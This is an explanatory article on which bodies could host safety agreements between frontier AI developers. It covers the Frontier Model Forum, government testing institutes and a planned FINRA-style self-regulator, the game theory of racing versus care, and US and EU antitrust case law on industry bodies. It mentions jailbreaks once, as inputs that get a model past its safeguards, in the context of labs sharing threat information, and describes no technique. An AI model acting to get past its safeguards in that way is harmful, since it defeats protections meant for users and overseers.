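# The Frontier Model Forum, industry bodies and government standards bodies as hosts for AI safety agreements

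## What AI companies might agree on, and who could host the agreement

In a cross-lab safety agreement, two or more developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) agree on how to keep their systems from doing serious harm. Their commitments can range from telling one another about a security flaw to all stopping the training of new models. Such an agreement needs a host, a body where the parties negotiate and record the terms, check on one another and deal with breaches. In the United States, the candidates include the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that four leading companies founded in 2023; government testing institutes; and a planned self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

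The parties are frontier developers, often called labs, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The term has no precise definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the Forum's own six members as the organisations at the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other lists differ, which matters for any agreement meant to cover the whole field.

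### Why one firm may hesitate to be careful alone

A developer that spends longer testing a model, or drops a product that looks dangerous, loses time and money and gives its rivals a chance to reach customers first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the first firm may gain customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Much of the benefit of care goes to people who never bought the product, so the careful firm cannot charge for it. When one firm cuts its testing to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Economists now know this problem well, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism.

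The argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that companies profit from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in some markets this is worth more than a head start. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe, to examine a bad case. Drug companies race one another without a general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive to sell.

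An example with two firms and invented numbers shows the structure of the problem. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A hurries** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by doing whatever B does, since being careful brings A 4 rather than 3 if B is careful, and hurrying brings A 2 rather than 0 if B hurries. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful then brings A 4*p* on average, and hurrying brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. So A does better by being careful when *p* is above two thirds. Neither firm has to threaten the other, because each needs only good grounds for believing that the other will be careful. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all keep to their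 posts.

If the reward for hurrying alone rises from 3 to 5, hurrying becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does (5 against 4, and 2 against 0), so both hurry and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 1 by breaking its word. An agreement holds only if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 1. The penalty might be a fine, exclusion from shared information, or the rival's return to hurrying in later rounds. If half of all breaches go unnoticed, the penalty for the other half has to be more than 2. An expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does, while one between 1 and 2 only turns the game back into a Stag Hunt, in which each firm still needs assurance about the other.

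A host can therefore help either by assuring firms that others will comply or by penalizing those that break the agreement, and assurance is much easier to provide. More generally, Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but not the other way round. They also warn that simple payoff tables leave out two complications: real firms may fall short without meaning to, and it may be unclear to everyone whether a firm has kept its promise.

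Which table is more accurate depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much rivals can see of each other's work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The result depends on a single measure of danger, the effective hazard, and two cutoffs. In the model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

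- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and "pacing" (keeping level with safety) are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one worked case, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 if it also keeps racing. Slowing first would therefore lose the leader about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to deter it.

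Secrecy makes this worse, because a firm that hides its newest model for some time before release can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that in much of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the hidden period is short enough. In the table, secrecy moves the 3 towards 5, and a host that can see unreleased models moves it back. The problem is harder below the lower cutoff, where both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so a hazard that is "low" in this sense may still be far too high for everybody else. Firms in that position have no commercial reason to agree to slow down, whoever hosts the agreement, so the pressure would have to come from outside.

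### Four kinds of agreement

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven forms of collaboration between labs. These fall into four kinds, ordered roughly from least to most difficult, legally and practically.

The easiest thing to agree on is exchanging information about flaws and threats. One lab might warn the others of a new "jailbreak" (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), an attempt to steal a model, or a sign that models are becoming useful for building weapons. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority of a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing is mutual and normally voluntary, so companies stop doing it if they fear that what they disclose will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a competitor. They have fairly little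 reason to cheat, since a firm that receives information without sharing its own avoids some embarrassment but gains little else. Legal trouble is also unlikely as long as they discuss safety and not prices or launch dates.

Testing one another's models goes further, because the tester learns about a rival's product. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's models, but only on models already released to the public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain the restriction. This is a guess, and ordinary commercial caution would also explain it, since access to an unreleased model would tell a rival what is coming and when. The restriction makes the tests less useful, because a test can prevent harm from a release only if it happens beforehand. Felstead separately lists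 sharing computing power for safety work and building test models together, which raise similar difficulties.

The third kind is a common standard or risk threshold. A standard might specify how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a threshold would specify which result obliges a developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. The science of testing is itself a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, points out that tests become outdated as models improve, that results come without margins of error, and that a certificate describes a system on one day, although the system keeps changing. A threshold can also keep a product off the market and, if the tests are expensive, keep out small competitors.

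Slowing or pausing together is the hardest kind of agreement. Felstead describes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models too. The developers investigate, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Every firm gives up revenue and would gain by secretly continuing. The arrangement also looks much like the deals to limit output that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on agreements in restraint of trade, is meant to stop. Felstead still thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available.

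The same pause can take four legal forms: each firm may stop on its own under public pressure; the firms may sign a contract with one another; each may sign separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails; or a law may require them to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk when firms stop on their own, considerable risk in a contract between them, a risk somewhere in between with a common auditor, and none when the law requires the pause. The legal risk of the same pause therefore depends largely on who hosts it.

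### The possible hosts

The simplest arrangement is a direct contract between firms, with no separate body as host. Felstead favours this for close technical work because it allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. But a contract covers only the firms that sign it, and they have to judge each other's compliance unless they appoint an outsider to do so.

An industry body, such as the Forum, is an organisation that an industry's firms set up, fund and govern. It gives them a regular place to meet and saves them from negotiating a separate agreement with each rival. Its main weakness is enforcing rules on its members. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more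 successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors it and can impose real sanctions. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of the second game.

Open standards organisations admit participants from well beyond the leading firms and publish their standards for anyone to adopt. US law is more lenient toward their standards work than toward most agreements between competitors. These organisations suit the third kind of agreement but are a poor host for the first, because nobody wants to discuss an unpatched security flaw in an open committee. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that labs pay for shared testing tools through a body such as MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, while funders outside the industry pay for the work of deciding what "safe" means.

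A statutory self-regulatory organisation is a private body with public backing. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises. Brokers that deal with the American public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion is a serious threat. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that the three companies were exploring something similar. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. Even if modelled on FINRA, such a body would start as an industry body, because FINRA's power over its members comes from the statute and the supervisor.

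Some government agencies can license and punish companies, while others only test models or write standards. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them. A government may also do no more than bring companies together. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord as voluntary, with no penalties and no agency in charge of compliance. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

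### Five questions to ask of a host

1. **Does it have the expertise?** The people who can test a frontier model properly work increasingly for the companies that build them. Skill is also worth little without access, which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies now grant at their own discretion, one release at a time. A host that does get into every lab before release becomes a prime target for spies, so it has to be able to keep secrets as well.

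2. **Is it independent of those it binds?** Money and board seats are the usual tests. Credit-rating agencies, which took their fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated, lost public trust in the financial crisis of 2008. FINRA's answer is a board on which public governors outnumber those from the industry.

3. **Can it enforce?** It must be able to discover a breach and then make the breach cost more than it gained. For an exchange of information, exclusion from the exchange may do. For a pause, where the gain from cheating could be a commanding lead, it probably would not.

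4. **What legal risk do participants run?** Competing firms do not escape competition law by meeting under an association's roof. The risk can also do its damage without a lawsuit, since cautious company lawyers may veto a plan that a court would have allowed.

5. **Whom does it reach?** The Forum has six members and the White House accord six corporate signatories, but only four companies are in both: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and neither list includes a Chinese developer. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may also be slow to accept the rulings of an American body that American companies pay for. Any capable developer outside the agreement is free to hurry while the members are careful, which puts the members in the corner of the table that pays 0.

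## How competition law came to treat industry bodies, 1890 to 2023

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, applies only when companies act together. A company can delay a product that looks dangerous without violating it, but if the company agrees on the same delay with a rival, both may have broken the law, however sensible the delay. Trade associations, standards bodies and licensing boards have tried to get around this rule ever since, mostly without success, and their failures largely determine what a host for a safety agreement can do.

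### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require at least two parties. Section 2 applies to a firm acting alone, but only if it monopolises a market or threatens to. A firm with several strong rivals can therefore slow down, raise its prices or stop selling, as long as it decides by itself.

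In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), Justice John Paul Stevens explained why the law is stricter about joint decisions than about those of a single firm. Joint decisions remove the independent choices on which a competitive market depends, and they are distinct events that a court can identify and forbid. A similar ban on single firms would have judges reviewing almost every internal business decision and would deter firms from competing hard.

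If one firm delays a product and a rival notices and does the same, they have made no agreement, even if both hoped for that outcome. But a court can infer an agreement from quite thin evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed films after their first run. The distributors complied. Nobody proved that they had spoken to one another, but the Supreme Court held that each had joined a scheme it knew the others had been invited to join. An outsider who proposes the same restraint to several competitors, and lets each know that the others have received the proposal, must contend with this precedent.

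*American Needle* concerned licences to make hats with football teams' logos. The 32 teams of the National Football League have separate owners, and in 1963 they set up a company to license their names and logos. In December 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for headwear. American Needle, a manufacturer that lost its licence as a result, sued. The teams argued that for licensing purposes they were one enterprise, which could not conspire with itself. Two lower courts accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it.

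The Court looked at substance rather than legal form, asking whether the arrangement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking". A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are separate legal entities but make decisions as one, so they cannot conspire under Section 1. The football teams acted through a single licensing company but remained separate decision-makers. To a hat manufacturer, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two potentially competing suppliers of trademarks. The Court acknowledged that the licensing company's decisions were a closer question than a direct vote of the teams, because the company had its own management and shared most of its revenue equally. It still held that Section 1 applied, because the teams controlled the company, owned the trademarks and had their own profits at stake.

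The members of an industry body are in the same position whenever they use it to decide something they would otherwise compete on. Stevens also observed that a joint venture under single management is generally a better way to run a cartel, because it lowers the risk that a member defects. A host is useful to firms that want to be careful together mainly because it can lower that same risk, which also makes it suspect under competition law.

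### How courts judge an agreement

Once a court finds an agreement, Section 1 applies, and the court must then decide whether the restraint is unreasonable. Stevens had explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that a literal reading of the statute would outlaw all of contract law. He traced the reasonableness test to a 1711 English case about the sale of a bakery, in which the court enforced the seller's promise not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The public lost a possible baker, but bakeries became easier to sell, which gave people more reason to build one up.

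Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without studying the industry because the agreements are so plainly harmful to competition. The rule covers price-fixing, dividing up customers or territories and, in most cases, agreeing to limit output. The rule of reason covers nearly everything else. In its modern form, the plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition, and the defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. A court may shorten this analysis when the answer is obvious. It may also exempt an output limit from the per se rule if the product could not exist without some cooperation, as with a sports league's fixture list.

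The two tests also carry different risks for defendants. The Justice Department brings criminal cases over per se offences, and executives can go to prison. A private plaintiff who wins under either test normally collects three times its losses, and can collect the full amount from any one conspirator, who has no right to contribution from the others. Defendants usually have a better chance under the rule of reason, but they spend more on lawyers and economists. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, complained to the federal antitrust agencies in June 2026 that rule-of-reason analysis is slow, expensive and hard to predict even for harmless arrangements.

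In older cases on trade associations, the Court applied the two tests to information sharing, which any host would have to handle. In 1921 it condemned a plan under which hardwood producers sent detailed sales reports to their association, which circulated them while its staff urged members to hold down production. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and figures on past sales without identifying the parties to any sale. An association may therefore share information among its members, but whether a particular exchange is lawful depends on its subject, its level of detail and what members do with the information.

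In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply dealers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court refused to apply the per se rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. An industry body can therefore expel members fairly freely if few companies need to belong, but it must be ready to justify an expulsion if membership is commercially vital. This is a difficulty for industry bodies because the threat of expulsion is effective only when membership is commercially vital.

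For most of the period after 2000, firms also had written guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under its main safe harbour, as ICLE describes it, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. The safe harbour did not cover per se offences or bind private plaintiffs, and it was of no use to a group of market leaders. The agencies withdrew the guidance in December 2024.

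### Socony-Vacuum and official encouragement, 1940

The oil companies that fixed prices in the 1930s had a better excuse than most. A huge discovery in East Texas in 1930 had flooded the market, and crude oil at one point sold for 10 to 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners with nowhere to store petrol had to sell it for whatever they could get. In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act let the President approve industry codes that would be exempt from antitrust law. The official in charge of the petroleum code told an industry committee that its task was to "stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis", and he approved four programmes under which the major companies bought up surplus petrol.

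In February 1935 the major oil companies started buying petrol again, this time without approval. In the Mid-Continent fields, their representatives met monthly and assigned each small refiner with a surplus to a large company, which bought the surplus at the going price. These spot sales came to less than 5 per cent of the petrol marketed in the Midwest. But the wholesalers' contracts tied their prices to the spot market, so keeping spot prices up also kept up the prices wholesalers paid. A jury convicted the companies.

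The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the classic statement of the per se rule. The Court held that it was no defence that the companies had paid fair market prices or that competition had been ruinous. Even if government employees had known of the programme and "winked at" it, the companies would have had no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain approval and they had not obtained it. Any approval would have ended when the statute expired in June 1935.

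A firm that relies on government encouragement therefore needs to name a statute that is still in force and show that it followed the statute's procedure. An official's support may well mean that the government does not prosecute, but it cannot stop a customer or an excluded competitor from suing for triple damages.

### Professional Engineers and the safety defence, 1978

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members and a code of ethics that forbade them to compete on price. Under a clause adopted in 1964, an engineer could not give a client any figure that would allow a price comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The Society defended this on grounds of public safety. It argued that bidding would push down fees, engineers on low fees would cut corners, and badly designed structures would endanger the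 people who used them.

The trial court rejected the defence without deciding whether price competition had led to dangerous work. The Society appealed on that point, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that no finding was needed. Under the rule of reason, courts consider an agreement's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. Justice Stevens called the Society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, he wrote, and an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that needs an exception has to ask Congress for one. An individual engineer remained free to refuse to discuss price until he understood the job.

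This decision is the most important precedent for any agreement between competitors to be careful. It rejects the argument that the public will be safer because firms compete less, but it does not forbid safety standards. Stevens accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, for instance by stopping deceptive bids, and noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety where these had no anticompetitive effect. Firms compete partly on safety, so a standard that helps buyers tell a safe product from a dangerous one may well make a market more competitive.

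Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* but found the majority's approach too strict. He left open whether the rule of reason, as applied to professions, could ever take account of benefits other than competition. Later majorities have not allowed for such benefits. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), which concerned limits on education-related benefits for college athletes, a unanimous Court again refused to give a restraint special treatment for serving a social purpose, and again referred such requests to Congress.

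In the engineers' case, the courts struck out the clause. They also barred the Society from adopting any official opinion, policy statement or guideline implying that competitive bidding was unethical, which means an association cannot avoid the law by turning a rule into advice.

### Hydrolevel and the association's own liability, 1982

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) looks like the kind of body people have in mind when they suggest leaving standards to experts. By the early 1980s it was a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, and volunteers did much of the work on its 400-odd codes. Its boiler code was advisory in principle, but 46 states had adopted it.

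That code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, brought out a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would comply. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME's stationery and in effect called Hydrolevel's device unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen pointed out this implication to customers.

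Hydrolevel complained and got a partial correction in 1972, but this did not undo the damage. ASME investigated after a newspaper story in 1974 and commended the vice president for his forthright conduct. His part in the letter became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee the next year. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit, for scrap value, and the companies behind the scheme had settled, which left ASME as the only defendant.

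ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three, with five of the six justices reasoning that the men had acted with its apparent authority. The letter was damaging because it carried ASME's reputation. Justice Harry Blackmun, for the majority, reasoned that only the organisation could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that excusing it from liability for acts it had not approved would reward it for ignoring them. The three dissenters objected partly because they thought plaintiffs would now sue non-profit bodies instead of the businesses that had profited.

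The deterrent seems to have worked in at least one case, since ASME introduced new procedures because of the lawsuit. Borrowed experts bring a host legal risk as well as skill. Almost everyone who understands the technology works for a company with something to gain, and the host can be held liable for what they do in its name.

### Petitioning government, and Allied Tube, 1988

Competitors are broadly free to lobby the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had paid for a deceptive publicity campaign to obtain laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid this, even when the purpose is to destroy a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials, and a 1972 decision extended it to petitions to courts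 and agencies. Lawyers call this Noerr-Pennington protection. It lets rival firms jointly call for a licensing law, a safety standard or a mandatory halt, and they are not liable for the effect on competition if the government agrees.

The protection does not cover a sham, in which a firm uses the process itself to harm a rival and has no real interest in the outcome, for example by filing hopeless lawsuits to exhaust the rival. It also does not cover commercial pressure on a government. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held in 1990 that they could lobby for higher fees but could not stop work together to get them. A joint halt meant to push a government into acting would have the same weakness.

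*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned whether the protection extends to lobbying a private standards body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that most state and local governments adopt more or less automatically. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the 1981 edition permit it. Steel conduit producers recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and paid more than $100,000 to register them and get them there. Group leaders used hand signals and walkie-talkies to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. On appeal, the association's board concluded that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

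Allied Tube, the largest steel producer in the group, argued that Noerr-Pennington protected it because the code was practically law. The Court rejected this argument because a private association has no official authority, answers to no electorate, and has many members with a financial interest in shutting out competitors. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied Tube either, since the rules had failed to keep those interests under control. But the Court also accepted that private standards can benefit competition when members judge proposals on their technical merits and the procedure keeps interested firms from biasing the result. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards bodies that meet these conditions.

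A vote count alone therefore gives a host little protection under competition law. The host also needs rules on who may vote and how many votes any one interest can control, and a record of reasons for its decisions that an engineer would recognise as technical.

### State boards and active supervision, 2015

Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law has not applied to the acts of American states as sovereigns, so giving a private body official status can seem like a way to reduce its legal risk. North Carolina had made its Board of Dental Examiners a state agency. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began to whiten teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, and from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the unlicensed whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Most of the complaints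 were about prices, and few mentioned harm to anybody. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six justices held that the board had no antitrust immunity. A board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only if it acts under a clear state policy to displace competition and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor cannot be a participant in the market, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance, since the mere potential for supervision is not enough.

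State-action immunity covers only regulation by the states, and Congress makes its own arrangements for federal regulation, but the Supreme Court used similar reasoning in two cases about the New York Stock Exchange. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokerages, without an explanation or a hearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review such decisions, so antitrust law applied. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), brokers were charging fixed commissions, which would normally be a clear per se offence. The Court held the exchange immune because the Commission had the power to review those rates and was using it. A private regulator is safest from antitrust liability when a public regulator actually reviews its individual decisions. FINRA regulates brokers under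 a securities statute and the oversight of the same Commission.

### What Congress has protected

The Court has repeatedly told industries that want an antitrust exemption to ask Congress, and Congress has granted some, including to farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers. Three more general statutes could apply to safety work in any industry.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, covers two or more parties that research, test, develop or produce something together, including by exchanging research information. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even if the parties have filed nothing. The parties can also limit the damages they might owe if, within 90 days of signing their written agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for. Once the government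 publishes a notice of the venture, a plaintiff who wins over conduct within the notice's scope recovers only its actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of three times its losses. The parties must file a new notice when members join. Production ventures must also meet conditions on the location of their main factories and the nationality of their owners.

The venture remains open to injunctions, government lawsuits and ordinary damages, and to paying a successful plaintiff's legal fees. A plaintiff who sues frivolously may have to pay the venture's fees. The larger limit is the Act's definition of a joint venture, which, as Felstead notes, excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes dividing markets, exchanging prices or marketing plans that the project does not need, and, with a narrow exception for protecting the venture's own contributions, restricting the parties'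 other research. The Act can therefore cover competitors who build a test together, but not a promise among them to stop their separate work. The Act has no expiry date and remains in force.

**Open standards organisations.** In 2004 Congress added standards development organisations to the same Act. To qualify, an organisation must plan or develop voluntary consensus standards through an open process with a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Courts automatically apply the rule of reason to its standards activities, but its liability is limited to single damages only if it notifies the two agencies within 90 days of starting an activity. Standards activities include interpreting an existing standard, but not fixing prices or dividing markets. This protection is also permanent.

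This protection does not extend to the members. The statute's definition of a standards development organisation excludes the parties that take part in it. A separate clause preserves full liability for anyone who takes part in an unlawful standards activity and works in or for a business likely to benefit directly from it, unless they are a full-time employee of the organisation. If the boiler affair happened today and ASME had filed its notice, ASME would probably owe Hydrolevel single damages, but McDonnell & Miller would still owe triple. Companies that want protection for themselves have to bring their work within the joint-research provisions, which carry their own exclusions. An industry body in which only the leading firms have a vote would also struggle to show the balance of interests that the 2004 amendment requires.

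**Voluntary agreements for national defence.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers much stronger protection and is much harder to use. The government has to start the process, and the procedure has several stages:

1. The President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, finds a condition that may directly threaten national defence or its preparedness programmes. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
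2. The responsible agency makes rules for the process, after consulting the Attorney General and the head of the FTC.
3. Firms negotiate at meetings that the government announces in advance, chairs and transcribes word for word. Interested outsiders may attend unless the subject justifies a closed session.
4. The Attorney General finds, in writing, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and publishes the finding.
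5. The agreement takes effect under government monitoring and lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

A firm that keeps to such an agreement has a complete defence to federal and state antitrust claims, including criminal charges. It must prove that it complied, and it loses the defence if its real purpose was to break antitrust law. The defence covers the participating companies, unlike the 2004 amendment, and it does not exclude limits on output. Section 708 is therefore, in principle, the only one of these statutes that could protect an agreement to hold something back. The best-known agreements have done the opposite, securing ships and tankers for the armed forces and, in 2020, medical supplies for the pandemic. Congress has exempted section 708 from the clause under which most of the Act periodically expires, so it stays in force when other powers lapse.

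All these steps are Congress's response to the problem in *Socony-Vacuum*. Officials may still approve an agreement between competitors, but only in public, for stated reasons and for a limited time.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between undertakings, concerted practices and decisions by associations of undertakings. Because the text names associations expressly, EU law does not need a ruling like *American Needle* to establish that it covers trade associations. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If an association's infringement concerns its members' activities, the limit is 10 per cent of the combined total turnover of the members active on the affected market, and members may have to pay if the association cannot.

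European law separates agreements that restrict competition by object, which resemble per se offences, from those that restrict it only by effect. Either kind can in theory be exempted under Article 101(3) if the parties show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Firms can also rely on safe harbours with legal force. Since July 2023, according to ICLE, these have covered joint research and development by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent, and specialisation agreements by those with up to 20 per cent. A venture that grows beyond its limit gets a two-year grace period. Leading firms in a concentrated market would probably exceed both limits from the start.

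The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements have no market-share test for technical standards. A standardisation agreement normally falls outside the ban if anyone in the affected market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and outsiders can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be legal, but its effects have to be examined. The guidelines treat a standard much more severely if its purpose is to exclude rivals, for example when a manufacturers' association sets a standard and then presses others not to sell products that don't meet it.

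The third condition is the difficult one for safety agreements. A safety threshold does little if nobody has to respect it, but an agreement that binds its participants can't use the easier route under the guidelines. The same guidelines are more generous to sustainability standards, which may bind those who sign up as long as they remain free to exceed the standard and the agreement meets several other conditions. It is unclear whether product safety standards could qualify as sustainability standards.

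The European courts have also been more willing than the American ones to weigh public purposes. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, even though it restricted competition, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The majority in *Professional Engineers* would probably have rejected that reasoning. In a group of sports cases in December 2023, however, the Court of Justice limited this approach to agreements that restrict competition by effect. Agreements that restrict competition by object, which usually include agreements between competitors to limit output, have to meet the stricter tests of the third paragraph.

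### Legal position by actor

| Actor | Position under Section 1 | Protection available, and what remains | Position under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single firm | Outside it, if the firm decides alone. Section 2 applies only to monopolising or threatening to. | Needs none. A court may still infer an agreement from a common invitation that rivals knowingly accept. | Outside it. A separate article governs dominant firms. |
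| Association | Inside it when members use it to decide matters on which they compete. Liable for volunteers acting with its apparent authority. | May petition government. Joint research gets the rule of reason and, after notice, single damages. | Covers its decisions expressly. |
| Member of an association | Inside it. Membership alone is not an offence, but taking part in an unlawful agreement is, with liability for the whole of the triple damages. | Same as for the association. The 2004 standards protection does not extend to members. A section 708 agreement gives participants a complete defence. | Inside it, and may have to contribute to the association's fine. |
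| Open standards organisation | Inside it, normally under the rule of reason. | Rule of reason guaranteed if its process is open and balanced. Single damages after notice. Injunctions and government suits remain possible. | Normally outside it if participation is open, the procedure transparent, compliance voluntary and access fair. |
| Supervised self-regulator | Inside it, unless a statute and real supervision displace antitrust law for the decision in question. | Immunity depends on a public body that reviews the substance and can veto it. Unsupervised decisions remain exposed. | Inside it, unless a public authority sets the criteria and keeps the final say. |
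| Government agency | Federal agencies are outside it, and so are states acting as sovereigns. | The agency's immunity does not pass to firms that it merely encourages. They need a statute and have to follow its procedure. | Outside it when using public powers. Firms remain liable for what they choose to agree. |

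## Voluntary pledges and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 and 2024

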